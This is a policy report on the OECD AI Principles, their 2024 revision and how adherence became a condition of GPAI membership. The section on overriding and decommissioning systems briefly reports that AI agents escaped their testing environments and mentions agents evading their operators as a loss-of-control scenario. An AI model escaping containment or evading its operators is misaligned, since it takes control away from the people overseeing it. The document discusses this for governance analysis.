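# The OECD AI Principles, their 2024 revision, and their role as the shared basis of the Global Partnership on AI

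## What the OECD AI Principles are and who has accepted them

The OECD AI Principles are ten short statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI) and what governments should do to help. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted them on 22 May 2019 in its Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation"). The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has revised it twice, in November 2023 and May 2024.

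The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries and headquarters in Paris. Its members use it to compare policies, collect statistics and agree on common standards in fields from taxation to privacy. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), launched in June 2020, brings governments and experts together to put responsible AI into practice. It merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024 and, according to the OECD, has had 46 member countries since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The merged partnership takes the Recommendation as its common basis, so what a government accepts in that text matters for both bodies.

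### A political commitment

The OECD Council, on which every member government has a seat, can adopt Decisions, which are legally binding on all members except those that abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. According to the notes printed with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Recommendation represents a political commitment and carries an "expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" it. An Adherent is an OECD member, or a non-member that has formally accepted the text.

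The commitment to "do their best" requires governments only to try, so they keep it even if they fail. Because the commitment is political, a government that never tries breaks its promise but does not break the law.

In May 2018 the OECD committee in charge of digital policy agreed to set up an expert group to work out what the principles might cover. The group had more than 50 members from ministries, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and it met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee, made up of government delegates, then turned the group's paper into a draft, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it in May 2019.

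The drafters wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. They confined it to matters specific to AI because the OECD already had standards on privacy, digital security and responsible business conduct. The general wording probably also made agreement easier, since governments that disagree about regulation can all sign a text that doesn't require them to regulate.

### The ten principles

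The Recommendation has two substantive sections. Section 1 contains five values-based principles. The Council recommends that Adherents "promote and implement" them, and it also calls directly on all AI actors to do the same according to their roles. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and data collection to operation and retirement. A hospital that runs a diagnostic AI system and the company that built it are both AI actors. The hospital's patients are stakeholders, a broader term for everyone involved in or affected by AI systems.

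In their current form the five principles come to this:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: stakeholders should steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as less inequality and a healthier natural environment.
- 1.2, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: AI actors should respect these values at every stage of a system's life and put safeguards in place, such as human oversight.
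- 1.3, transparency and explainability: AI actors should let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should give those it affects enough information to understand its output and challenge it.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing unreasonable risks.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper working of their systems, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks continuously.

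Principles 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 set out what "AI actors should" do, whereas principle 1.4, on safety, states that "AI systems should be" robust, secure and safe without specifying who must make them so. The opening of Section 1 gives that responsibility to AI actors in general, but it leaves open how a developer and its customer should divide the work.

Section 2 is for governments alone. The Council recommends that Adherents carry out five policies at home and in their dealings with each other, with special attention to small and medium-sized firms:

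- 2.1, research and development: governments should consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI and in open datasets, and encourage private investment in both.
- 2.2, an inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem: governments should foster access to data, computing power, connectivity and ways of sharing knowledge about AI.
- 2.3, an enabling and interoperable policy environment: governments should ease the path of trustworthy AI from the laboratory into use, for instance through controlled trials, and adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition.
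- 2.4, human capacity and the labour market: governments should equip people with the skills to use AI and support workers whom it displaces.
- 2.5, international co-operation: governments should work together on sharing knowledge, on technical standards and on comparable measurements of AI.

Section 2 uses mild verbs ("consider", "encourage", "promote") and does not require a new law or regulator. It also leans towards growth, since most of its commitments are to fund AI, supply it with infrastructure and prepare workers for it. The restraints on AI are in Section 1, where the detailed wording is usually addressed first to AI actors. Governments take on the rights and safety provisions through a single clause, in which Adherents agree to promote and implement Section 1 but are left to decide how.

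### What counts as an AI system

The definition of an AI system determines what all ten principles cover. Under the current definition, an AI system is machine-based and works out from its input what output to produce. The output might be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content such as text and images, and it can affect either a physical or a virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The definition adds that systems differ in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment", meaning how much they continue to change once in use.

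This wording dates from 8 November 2023, when the Council changed the definition and left the ten principles alone. Systems that write text and produce images had become widely available, and the main purpose was to make clear that the Recommendation applies to them, so the Council added "content" to the list of outputs. Smaller edits made clear that a system's objectives need not be explicit and that its input may come from humans or machines. The Council also replaced "real" environments with "physical" ones, to match other international texts, and acknowledged that some systems keep evolving after release. In December 2023 the digital policy committee approved an explanatory memorandum to go with the new definition. Several lawmakers have since borrowed the definition.

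The definition contains no threshold of size or capability, so a small bank's credit-scoring model falls under the same principles as the most powerful general-purpose system. Any difference in treatment has to come from qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context", which recur throughout Section 1.

### Members, Adherents and the G20

A government can be linked to these principles by joining the OECD, by adhering to the Recommendation as a non-member, or by welcoming the version that the G20 drew from it. These are easy to confuse, but they commit a government to quite different things.

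Joining the OECD is the largest and slowest step. Romania accepted the Recommendation in May 2019. In January 2022 the OECD agreed to take the first step in accession discussions with Romania, Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia and Peru. ACTMedia's *Romania remains fully committed to joining OECD as soon as possible* (2026) reported that the Romanian prime minister was still affirming the goal of membership in November 2026. Romania has been an Adherent on AI throughout, without being an OECD member.

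A non-member of the OECD that adheres to the Recommendation adheres to this text alone. The OECD Council invites all non-Adherents to adhere, and the procedure is simple, as the European Union's case shows. The EU takes part in the OECD's work but is not a member. In April 2024 the European Commission told the EU's member states that it intended to declare the Union's adherence at the OECD's ministerial meeting on 2 and 3 May. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that national delegations examined the text on 23 April and had no reservations. Adherence then still required the member states' formal approval, a declaration by the Commission and the OECD Secretariat's acceptance of that declaration.

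A few weeks after the OECD acted, the digital and trade ministers of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, attached "G20 AI Principles" to their June 2019 statement. They described the principles as non-binding and drawn from the OECD Recommendation. Later that month, the G20 heads of government repeated both points in the Osaka Leaders' Declaration, where they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles" (G20, 2019).

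The annex, dated 9 June, reproduces all the principles (1.1 to 1.5) and recommendations (2.1 to 2.5) of the 2019 Recommendation, including the line that governments should work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", although several G20 countries are not OECD members. But the G20 (2019) "supports" only Section 1, the principles, and "takes note of" Section 2, the recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, to take note of a text is to acknowledge it without endorsing it. In 2020 the G20's digital ministers supported both sections, in a statement reproduced in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*. Each committed to advance the principles, but only "in accordance with national priorities", which lets every government set its own pace.

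The annex leaves out everything that surrounds the ten principles in the OECD text, including the definitions, so the G20 version refers to "AI actors" and the "AI system lifecycle" without saying what either term means. It also has no clause on adherence and does not instruct a standing committee to report on how governments carry out the principles.

China and Russia accepted this shorter text as members of the G20, and so supported its statement that AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Neither belongs to the OECD or has adhered to the Recommendation. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the United States had signed and China had not. China and Russia are therefore not expected to make best efforts to implement the Recommendation, as Adherents are, and the OECD does not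 review them as Adherents.

Such different governments could probably support the same sentence because each can interpret it to fit its own practice, so their support is weak evidence that they agree about democracy. Neither the OECD text nor the G20 text is legally binding, so an Adherent differs from a government that has merely welcomed the G20 principles only in procedure, chiefly the periodic review. The G20 version has given governments outside the OECD a vocabulary in common with those inside, and a G20 AI task force was still referring to the 2019 principles in September 2025.

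The two texts also now differ, because the OECD revised its principles in May 2024 and the G20 annex still has the 2019 wording. Support for the G20 principles therefore does not extend to the passages on misinformation and safety that the OECD added in 2024.

### The Adherents

The Recommendation's first 42 Adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries, which AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) listed. Two of the six, Colombia and Costa Rica, have since joined the OECD. The 2024 Report to Council, the OECD's five-year review of the Recommendation (OECD, 2024), gives the Adherents as of December 2023, and later announcements add two more.

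| Date | Adherents | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 42 | 36 OECD members; Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru, Romania |
| December 2023 | 46 | 38 OECD members; Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore, Ukraine |
| May 2024 | 47 | The same, with the European Union |
| June 2025 | 48, by addition | The same, with Saudi Arabia |

Of the 38 OECD members, 22 are EU states: Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, the Slovak Republic, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden. The other 16 are Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Korea and New Zealand. Malta and Romania adhered separately, so Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus were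 the only EU states not on the December 2023 list in their own right.

The latest total is slightly uncertain. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, on the 2024 update, and its overview of the Principles both give 47 jurisdictions, including the EU. But Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported that the kingdom had become one of ten Adherents from outside the OECD. That matches the eight of 2023 plus the EU and Saudi Arabia, and brings the total to 48. Saudi Arabia's entry into GPAI in 2026 supports the higher figure, because new GPAI members must adhere first, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The overview page is probably out of date.

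The list of Adherents differs from GPAI's membership. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered to the Recommendation but do not belong to GPAI. India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but were not among the Adherents in December 2023.

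## What the 2024 revision changed on safety and misinformation

The 2024 Report to Council judged the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" after five years and proposed adding to it rather than rewriting it. Readers can see the effect of the additions by comparing Annex A of GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which copies the ten principles of 2019 word for word, with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gives the text that ministers adopted on 3 May 2024.

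*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) identifies three new provisions in the values-based principles. One is about stopping or correcting a system that misbehaves, and two are about false content and the quality of information. The other edits amended or moved existing sentences.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| False content | No mention | 1.2(a): AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI" |
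| Safeguards for rights | 1.2: for example, "human determination" | 1.2(b): for example, "human agency and oversight"; safeguards should also cover misuse |
| Unreasonable risks | 1.4: safety | 1.4(a): safety and security |
| Stopping or correcting a system | No mention | 1.4(b): mechanisms to override, repair or decommission it |
| Information integrity | No mention | 1.4(c): mechanisms "where technically feasible" |
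| Traceability and risk management | 1.4, on safety | 1.5(b) and (c), on accountability |
| Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Harmful bias; human rights, including safety, security and privacy; labour and intellectual property rights |

Changes on other subjects were smaller. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should now disclose a system's capabilities and limitations and, "where feasible and useful", the data and logic behind its output, because the Report called for more clarity about what they owe to whom. Principle 1.5 adds responsible business conduct, because the Report predicted that AI actors would depend increasingly on co-operation with suppliers, users and others. Principle 1.1 names environmental sustainability, which the Report described as far more important than in 2019. Under Principle 2.3, governments should make their AI rules interoperable (compatible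 with each other), a request made when many were writing new ones.

### Which risks governments named

In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its AI working party. One question asked them to choose from a list the five risks of advanced AI systems that mattered most to their country or region. The OECD reported that most Adherents saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks. Most also considered worsening bias and discrimination, and risks to safety, to be major. Three added threats to security, damage to social cohesion, and threats to human rights and democratic processes.

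The survey does not support the phrase "most Adherents". The Recommendation had 46 Adherents, but the note under the chart of risks gives only seven respondents. That number may be a misprint, since the matching chart of opportunities gives seventeen, but even seventeen would be little more than a third of Adherents. The governments that responded also chose their answers from a list that someone else had written.

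Respondents were also unsure how much the Principles could do about these risks. Several called them valuable but insufficient without further measures such as regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles are effective against frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of their time.

The survey gives some support to the new wording on misinformation but less to the clause on overriding systems, because the Report's summary of the answers does not mention loss of control. The closest topic it mentions is aligning AI systems' objectives with human values, which respondents ranked as an important policy priority, behind governance and responsible use.

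### Overriding, repairing and decommissioning

The main safety addition, clause 1.4(b), calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". In a bank that uses a credit-scoring model, for example, a loan officer might override a refusal, engineers might repair the model by retraining it on better data, and the bank might decommission it if that failed.

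The Report justified the clause by citing the debate on whether humans could lose control over AI systems, which it called a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* included a roundtable on this risk. A later government statement, on the UK Parliament's website, listed loss of control, misuse and sudden leaps in capability as three potential harms that attendees had recognised as "particularly pressing".

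In its public article explaining the update, however, the OECD wrote that the Principles deal with tangible risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which it studies by other means. Yet loss of control over advanced AI was largely a hypothetical scenario in May 2024. The two accounts are compatible only because the clause's term "undesired behaviour" is general enough to cover both a chatbot that insults customers and an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that evades its operators.

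The scenario has since become less hypothetical. In December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, giving their own views in the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, wrote that agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had recently escaped their testing environments. They added that the incidents had fuelled the debate about whether AI development should slow down.

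Under 1.4(b), "mechanisms should be in place", but the clause doesn't specify who must provide them or who decides that harm is "undue" or behaviour "undesired". It calls only for the ability to stop a system, so an operator who has an off switch but never uses it arguably complies.

The clause governments agreed to is also weaker than the OECD's descriptions of it. In the background notes printed with the Recommendation, the OECD describes a change that lets people override, repair or decommission systems safely "by human interaction". That phrase would require that a person be able to step in, but the clause ministers adopted omits it, so an automatic cut-off run by another AI system would be enough. The difference hardly matters for the credit-scoring model, but it matters a lot for the loss-of-control problem, where the worry is whether humans keep final control. In its press release,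 the OECD also promised "robust mechanisms and safeguards", but the clause has only "mechanisms".

### Misuse, oversight and the move to accountability

Under the 2019 text, AI systems were already meant to work properly and without unreasonable safety risk under "foreseeable use or misuse". In the 2024 revision, clause 1.2(b) also calls on AI actors to put safeguards in place against risks from intentional misuse, unintentional misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The clause is not limited to foreseeable misuse.

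The Report's reason was that people can adapt AI systems to purposes for which they were not designed. Some will do so maliciously, for cyber-attacks or disinformation, and others by mistake. The clause calls only for safeguards that suit the context and match the state of the art, so a developer is probably excused for lacking a protection that does not yet exist.

In the same clause, the revision replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The new phrase is easier to apply because oversight implies a person who watches the system and can intervene. But "such as" still precedes it, so human oversight remains an example of a safeguard, not a requirement. Clause 1.2(b) therefore only partly makes up for the missing "by human interaction" in 1.4(b).

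The revision also moved two existing duties, traceability and systematic risk management, from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5. Traceability means keeping records of data, processes and decisions so that someone can later work out why a system produced a given output. Systematic risk management means looking for risks and dealing with them at every phase of a system's life. The Report argued that both duties serve all the values-based principles, not only safety. For instance, a rejected job applicant who suspects discrimination needs the same records as an engineer investigating an accident.

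The move also left principle 1.4 without any mention of who must act, a side effect that the Report does not discuss. In 2019, these two duties were the only parts of the principle addressed to "AI actors". Responsibility for safety is now set out in 1.5(c), under which AI actors manage risks, including safety risks, according to "their roles, the context, and their ability to act".

The reshuffle also affects statistics on national AI rules. Giardini and Fritz match 74 types of regulatory requirement in these rules to the Principles. After they adjusted the matching to the new text, accountability's share rose to 32% and safety's share fell, though no country had changed a rule. Comparisons of national laws by OECD principle from before and after May 2024 therefore need some care.

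### Two clauses on false content

The Recommendation uses "misinformation", "disinformation" and "information integrity" without defining them. The OECD defined all three in a separate standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity*, which its Council adopted seven months later, on 17 December 2024.

Under that standard, misinformation is verifiably false or misleading information that people share unknowingly and without meaning to deceive, manipulate or harm anyone. Disinformation is false, manipulated or misleading content that people knowingly and intentionally create or share for those purposes. The same story can be disinformation when the person who invented it spreads it and misinformation when a neighbour who believes it passes it on. Information integrity results from an environment that promotes access to accurate, reliable, evidence-based and plural sources,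 so that people can make informed choices.

Principle 1.2(a) of the AI Recommendation makes addressing misinformation and disinformation part of what AI actors must do to respect human rights and democratic values, with no exception for technical difficulty. However, "addressing" could mean deleting a post, labelling it, showing it to fewer people or publishing a correction. The phrase "amplified by AI" is also slightly odd, because it fits a recommendation algorithm that spreads a lie written by a human better than a program that produces a new fake. The Report raised concerns about both the creation and the spread of realistic synthetic content, and about the effects on public debate, markets, violence and democratic processes, so the drafters probably meant to cover both.

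A separate clause, 1.4(c), calls for mechanisms to "bolster" information integrity. It does not specify who should act, and it applies only "where technically feasible". The aim in the Report was to keep AI systems from damaging people's ability to find accurate and varied sources. The feasibility condition probably reflects the limits of tools such as watermarks, which are signals embedded in AI-made media so that software can recognise it. A company that can show that no watermark works for its product can rely on this condition, but 1.2(a) still applies to it.

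The December 2024 standard is far more specific and is addressed to governments. It recommends that they help people judge where AI-generated content comes from, for example through labels and watermarks. It also recommends that they encourage or require online platforms to work with AI companies on showing where such content comes from, particularly in elections, and that they clarify what public officials must do about AI-generated material they publish. Like the AI Recommendation, the standard is not legally binding, and non-members adhere to it separately.

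### The free-expression objection

Anyone who has to act against false content must first decide what is false, and a government or company with that power can use it against its critics. Including misinformation makes this problem worse because it also covers people who are honestly mistaken. The OECD's members conceded much of this in the December standard. Its preamble states that "disinformation" is difficult to define, that laws against legal but harmful content can unduly limit free expression, and that governments themselves damage information integrity when they create or amplify disinformation.

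In its *Note on OECD Draft Recommendation on Information Integrity* (2024), the Centre for Law and Democracy, a human rights organisation, objected that the draft's definition of disinformation did not make clear whether a person must know that the content is false or merely that they are sharing it. The OECD Council kept the wording. An activist who sincerely believes a false story about a company, and shares it to hurt the company, could arguably fall under the definition. The Centre does not oppose the aim of the standard, and wanted the OECD to go further and cover lawful speech that harasses people or attacks them for their identity.

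Both clauses in the AI Recommendation include a safeguard for freedom of expression. Under 1.2(a), AI actors should address false content "while respecting freedom of expression" and other rights under applicable international law. Under the other clause, mechanisms for information integrity should also ensure respect for freedom of expression. The reference to international law in 1.2(a) is more useful because it points to an existing test. Under Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Centre cites, a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary for that aim. But the Covenant binds states, and most AI actors are companies or individuals.

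Neither clause provides for an appeal or independent review, or gives a rule for when the two aims conflict. A platform could claim to comply whether it deleted a great deal or almost nothing. The December standard does recommend that platforms let users appeal moderation decisions, and that governments report publicly on their own requests to remove content.

### A model that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that such models cannot be recalled after release. If a developer discovers that its model readily helps with cyber-attacks after thousands of people have downloaded it, the developer cannot take those copies back. Users can also get around the built-in safeguards by further training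 or clever prompting.

The developer can take the files off its website and publish a corrected version, but it cannot repair or decommission copies others have downloaded. Clause 1.4(b) still applies in part, because each person running a copy is an AI actor and can switch that copy off. Relying on them to do so works for a hospital or a careful hobbyist, but not for the attacker whose misuse is the reason to withdraw the model.

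The text doesn't settle whether the developer should have released the weights, because it supports two readings about equally well. One is that a developer should not publish a system that it can't later decommission. The other is that "as appropriate" exempts open-weight models, for which a recall mechanism makes no sense. The most practical guidance is in 1.5(c), which ties risk management to each phase of a system's life and to the actor's ability to act. A developer's ability to act is greatest just before release, so that is when it should test for dangerous uses. The clause doesn't say what level of danger should stop a release.

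The same revision also recommended that governments consider investing in open-source tools, which the Report described as critical to AI's development so far. GPAI's later work has not resolved the tension. Its August 2025 primer for policymakers, introduced in the OECD's *AI openness*, is a guide to the "complex trade-offs" of open models.

### An unlabelled political video

Suppose a campaign volunteer uses a commercial AI tool to make a video of a rival candidate confessing to a crime, and posts it without a label three days before an election. The volunteer operates an AI system and so is an AI actor, as is the company behind the tool. The platform is also an AI actor if an AI system chooses what its users see. A voter who only forwards the video is not an AI actor, so little in the Principles applies to that voter.

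The video is clearly disinformation, and under 1.2(a) the volunteer, the tool's maker and the platform should all address it. The volunteer should not have made it. The clause doesn't specify whether the two companies should label the video, limit its spread or remove it, or how quickly they should act. With three days left, a slow response may come too late to matter. If the companies disagree about who is responsible, the Principles provide only the general rule that each should act according to its role.

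The Principles also contain no clear duty to label AI-generated content. Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should make people aware of "their interactions with AI systems", which fits a conversation with a chatbot but is hard to apply to watching a video. A watermark, if feasible, would be an obvious mechanism under 1.4(c), but that clause does not specify who should add it. The December standard comes closer because it includes recommendations on provenance in elections and on identifying advertisements, but it also leaves each government to decide whether to encourage platforms to act or require them to.

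If the AI-made video instead shows the candidate delivering a speech that she really gave, or is an obvious parody, it isn't disinformation and 1.2(a) gives no reason to act against it. Some voters may still want to know that a machine made it. The 2024 text leaves it to national law to decide whether they are entitled to know.

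## How the Principles became a condition of GPAI membership

GPAI's founders loosely linked it to the Recommendation from the start. In the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), fourteen countries and the European Union promised to support AI consistent with human rights and their shared democratic values, "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". This committed them to the values in the Recommendation but not to the Recommendation itself. A stricter promise would have been awkward because India, Singapore and the EU were founders but not among the first 42 Adherents.

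France and Canada had proposed the partnership to bring AI research and government policy closer together. The founders planned four expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montréal and Paris would support the experts, and the OECD would host a secretariat for the governments.

### Two ways to join

By November 2022, GPAI required each applicant to confirm that it endorsed the values in the Recommendation. This rule was in the Terms of Reference that GPAI members approved that month in Tokyo. A country could meet it by adhering to the Recommendation or, if it had not adhered, by endorsing Annex A, which contained only the Recommendation's ten principles from 2019.

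Annex A therefore had no definition of an AI system and no instruction to report on what governments had done. It also let a country join GPAI without going through the OECD's adherence procedure, which may have suited governments that saw the OECD as a club of rich countries.

Besides requiring countries to endorse the Principles, GPAI's governments considered each applicant's record of promoting responsible AI and the expertise available in its region. Individual experts and observers had to commit to the same values.

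The Terms of Reference divided the work between GPAI and the OECD. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and implementing the Annex A principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it was to stay out of national defence. Its experts produced datasets, tools and reports, and every publication had to carry a notice that GPAI was separate from the OECD.

GPAI's members could amend their Terms of Reference, including the copy of the principles in Annex A, by a two-thirds vote. They could therefore have adopted the OECD's new wording after May 2024, but there is no sign that they did in the two months before the merger.

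### How the merger came about

The merger arose from the need to replace the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat. That agreement was due to end in December 2023. In its concept note on the merger, GPAI (2024) wrote that members had spent 2023 negotiating a replacement without success, but it did not give the reason. Members extended the agreement to 30 June 2024, and a working group of initially 18 governments met five times between January and May to decide what should follow.

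On 7 March 2024 the working group offered GPAI's Executive Council, made up of representatives of all member governments, two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership the same day. It approved the final concept note on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement would have run out two days after that deadline, so ministers had very little time to reopen the terms.

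One argument for merging was cost. A joint body needed only one secretariat, and the OECD's core budget would provide most of its funding. Members that do not pay into that budget would contribute EUR 20,000 a year, whereas the GPAI secretariat had been costing each member EUR 54,000.

The argument against the merger was that GPAI would lose its independence. In December 2023, GPAI's ministers had promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". They repeated those words at their meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, in the declaration that announced the merger. Paragraph 9 of the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024) set out a partnership of equals between all OECD members and GPAI countries. The partnership would keep GPAI's name and operate "on the basis of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence".

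Published membership figures are hard to compare because some include the EU and others don't. The Government of Serbia's *Serbia becomes member of Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence* gave 29 members in November 2022. If that figure includes the EU, as the founders' total of fifteen did, GPAI then had 28 member countries. OECD (2024) counted 44 countries at the merger, excluding the EU.

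| Date | Countries | Who they were, besides the EU |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 14 | The founders |
| November 2022 | 28 | 22 OECD members; Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia, Singapore |
| July 2024 | 44 | All 38 OECD members, and the same six |
| February 2026 | 46 | The same, with Malta and Saudi Arabia |

On these figures, the merger added 16 countries to GPAI, all of them OECD members that had not previously joined. They did not have to apply, and as OECD members they had already accepted the Recommendation.

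### Equal footing and admission by consensus

For the six countries outside the OECD, the main safeguard in the merger was the promise of equal footing. GPAI defined this in the concept note as no distinctions between members "in any aspect of the operation of the integrated partnership". Serbia, for example, has the same say as the United States over the work programme, the choice of chairs and the admission of new members. The OECD was also arranging for nationals of every member to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. One member asked for the note to be clearer about equal footing and control of the budget, which suggests it had doubts about the promise.

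The promise of equal footing has limits. GPAI works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and the budget its members approve becomes part of the OECD's budget, which the OECD adopts. More importantly, equal footing does not extend to the Recommendation, which only the OECD Council can amend. GPAI members outside the OECD have no seat on the Council. India, for example, can help decide whether Egypt may join GPAI, but it has no vote on the Recommendation, which Egypt must accept.

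The merger also made it easier to block a country from joining GPAI. Under the 2022 rules, members voted on an application only if one of them objected, and a two-thirds majority could then admit the applicant. If all 29 members had voted, 20 could have admitted a country over the objections of the other nine. Admission now requires consensus, so a single government can block an applicant, even over a dispute unrelated to AI.

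The change may be smaller in practice than it appears. Serbia's government reported that GPAI had admitted it by consensus in 2022, when the rules did not require consensus. But members can no longer admit an applicant over a single member's objection, as the old rule allowed.

### The conditions today

A country that wants to join must now meet three conditions, which the OECD sets out on its page about GPAI:

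- adhere to the Recommendation;
- show that it actively promotes responsible AI, grounded in human rights, at home and internationally;
- show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work.

A government that wants to join GPAI first writes to the secretariat, which may invite it to fill in an application form and to attend meetings while its application is considered. All the members see the form, and if they agree to admit the country, it completes the process by exchanging letters with the OECD. It must also pay EUR 20,000 a year and continue to meet the membership conditions after it joins.

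The last two conditions closely resemble what GPAI considered in 2022. The main change is to the first, because endorsing Annex A is no longer enough. The requirement also became firmer after the merger. The concept note mentioned adherence to the Principles only as an example ("agreed conditions such as"), but the current page makes it compulsory.

### India, Senegal and Serbia

At the time of the merger, 41 of the 44 countries had adhered to the Recommendation. The other three, India, Senegal and Serbia, were not on the OECD's list of Adherents in December 2023.

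They have probably not adhered since, because Saudi Gazette counted ten Adherents from outside the OECD in June 2025, and others already make up that number. If the newspaper left out the EU because it is not a state, at most one of the three countries could be among the ten.

It is therefore unclear which version of the principles these governments have accepted, though the concept note suggests it was the 2019 version. In the note, GPAI justified bringing everyone together by saying that each member had adhered to either the Recommendation or the principles in Annex A. Countries that had not adhered to the Recommendation must have relied on Annex A, which still had the 2019 wording.

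The declarations appear to refer to the 2024 version of the Recommendation. In New Delhi, two months after the OECD revised it, ministers reaffirmed their "collective commitment" to the Recommendation without naming a year. Such a reference normally means the text in force. The word "reaffirm" was odd for India, Senegal and Serbia, which had not adhered to the Recommendation, but the ministers made the declaration on behalf of a group that included all three.

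Suppose another member asked India how it encourages developers to ensure people can override a misbehaving AI system. India could reply that Annex A has no such clause. The other government could answer that India hosted the meeting at which ministers based the partnership on the Recommendation, which by then included that clause. The second argument is politically stronger, because India would find it hard to claim that it had endorsed a text the OECD had already replaced. But India has still not made the formal commitment of an Adherent.

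A newcomer in India's position would have to adhere to the Principles before joining, so GPAI requires more of new members than of some old ones. A quick merger probably depended on letting the old members stay on the terms they had accepted, since India was GPAI's chair at the time and Serbia was next in line. As a result, India and Serbia, which appear not to have adhered to GPAI's founding text, helped to lead it until the end of 2025, each alongside the Slovak Republic.

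### Adherents outside GPAI

Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine are Adherents but do not belong to GPAI. To join, each would still have to apply, meet the other two conditions, pay the annual fee and get the agreement of every existing member.

It is slightly perverse that India votes on GPAI's work and Egypt does not, since Egypt has formally accepted more of the OECD's text. Romania probably loses less by staying out, because it belongs to the EU, which takes part in GPAI. The partnership can also invite non-members to observe its meetings or discuss particular subjects, so countries that adhere to the Principles without being members are not necessarily excluded completely.

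### The missing reference to UNESCO

In the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024, GPAI's ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD Recommendation and, in the same sentence, to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 2021. Only the OECD Recommendation served as the basis of the partnership.

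Five months later, the reference to UNESCO was missing from the draft declaration for GPAI's ministerial meeting in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. A UNESCO representative was on the list of participants. When someone suggested adding a reference, the Serbian chair replied that the membership "was not fully aligned" on this and proposed keeping the text that members had negotiated, according to the summary record (GPAI, 2024). She also stressed that working with UNESCO remained important to GPAI.

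The final text of the Belgrade Declaration refers several times to the OECD AI Principles and does not mention UNESCO. GPAI (2024) committed itself in the declaration to building on the Principles and looked forward to new members that shared its commitment to them.

The record does not show who objected or why. Because GPAI works by consensus, one government could have kept the reference out, so the omission is weak evidence that members in general had turned away from UNESCO. Members could also register a disagreement without blocking the text. One delegation accepted the declaration's language on gender but attached a written note explaining how it understood the term.

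Even so, the omission of the UNESCO reference matters more to some members than to others. India, Senegal and Serbia belong to UNESCO and could take part as members in adopting its text, but they had no such role in the OECD Council. The only AI standard that the Belgrade Declaration names is one that these countries cannot amend.

One delegation needed more time to get approval at home, so the declaration was not final when the ministers left Belgrade. Tanjug (2024), the Serbian news agency, reported on 26 December that all 44 member countries and the EU had consented to it.

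### The Council meeting planned for Bratislava

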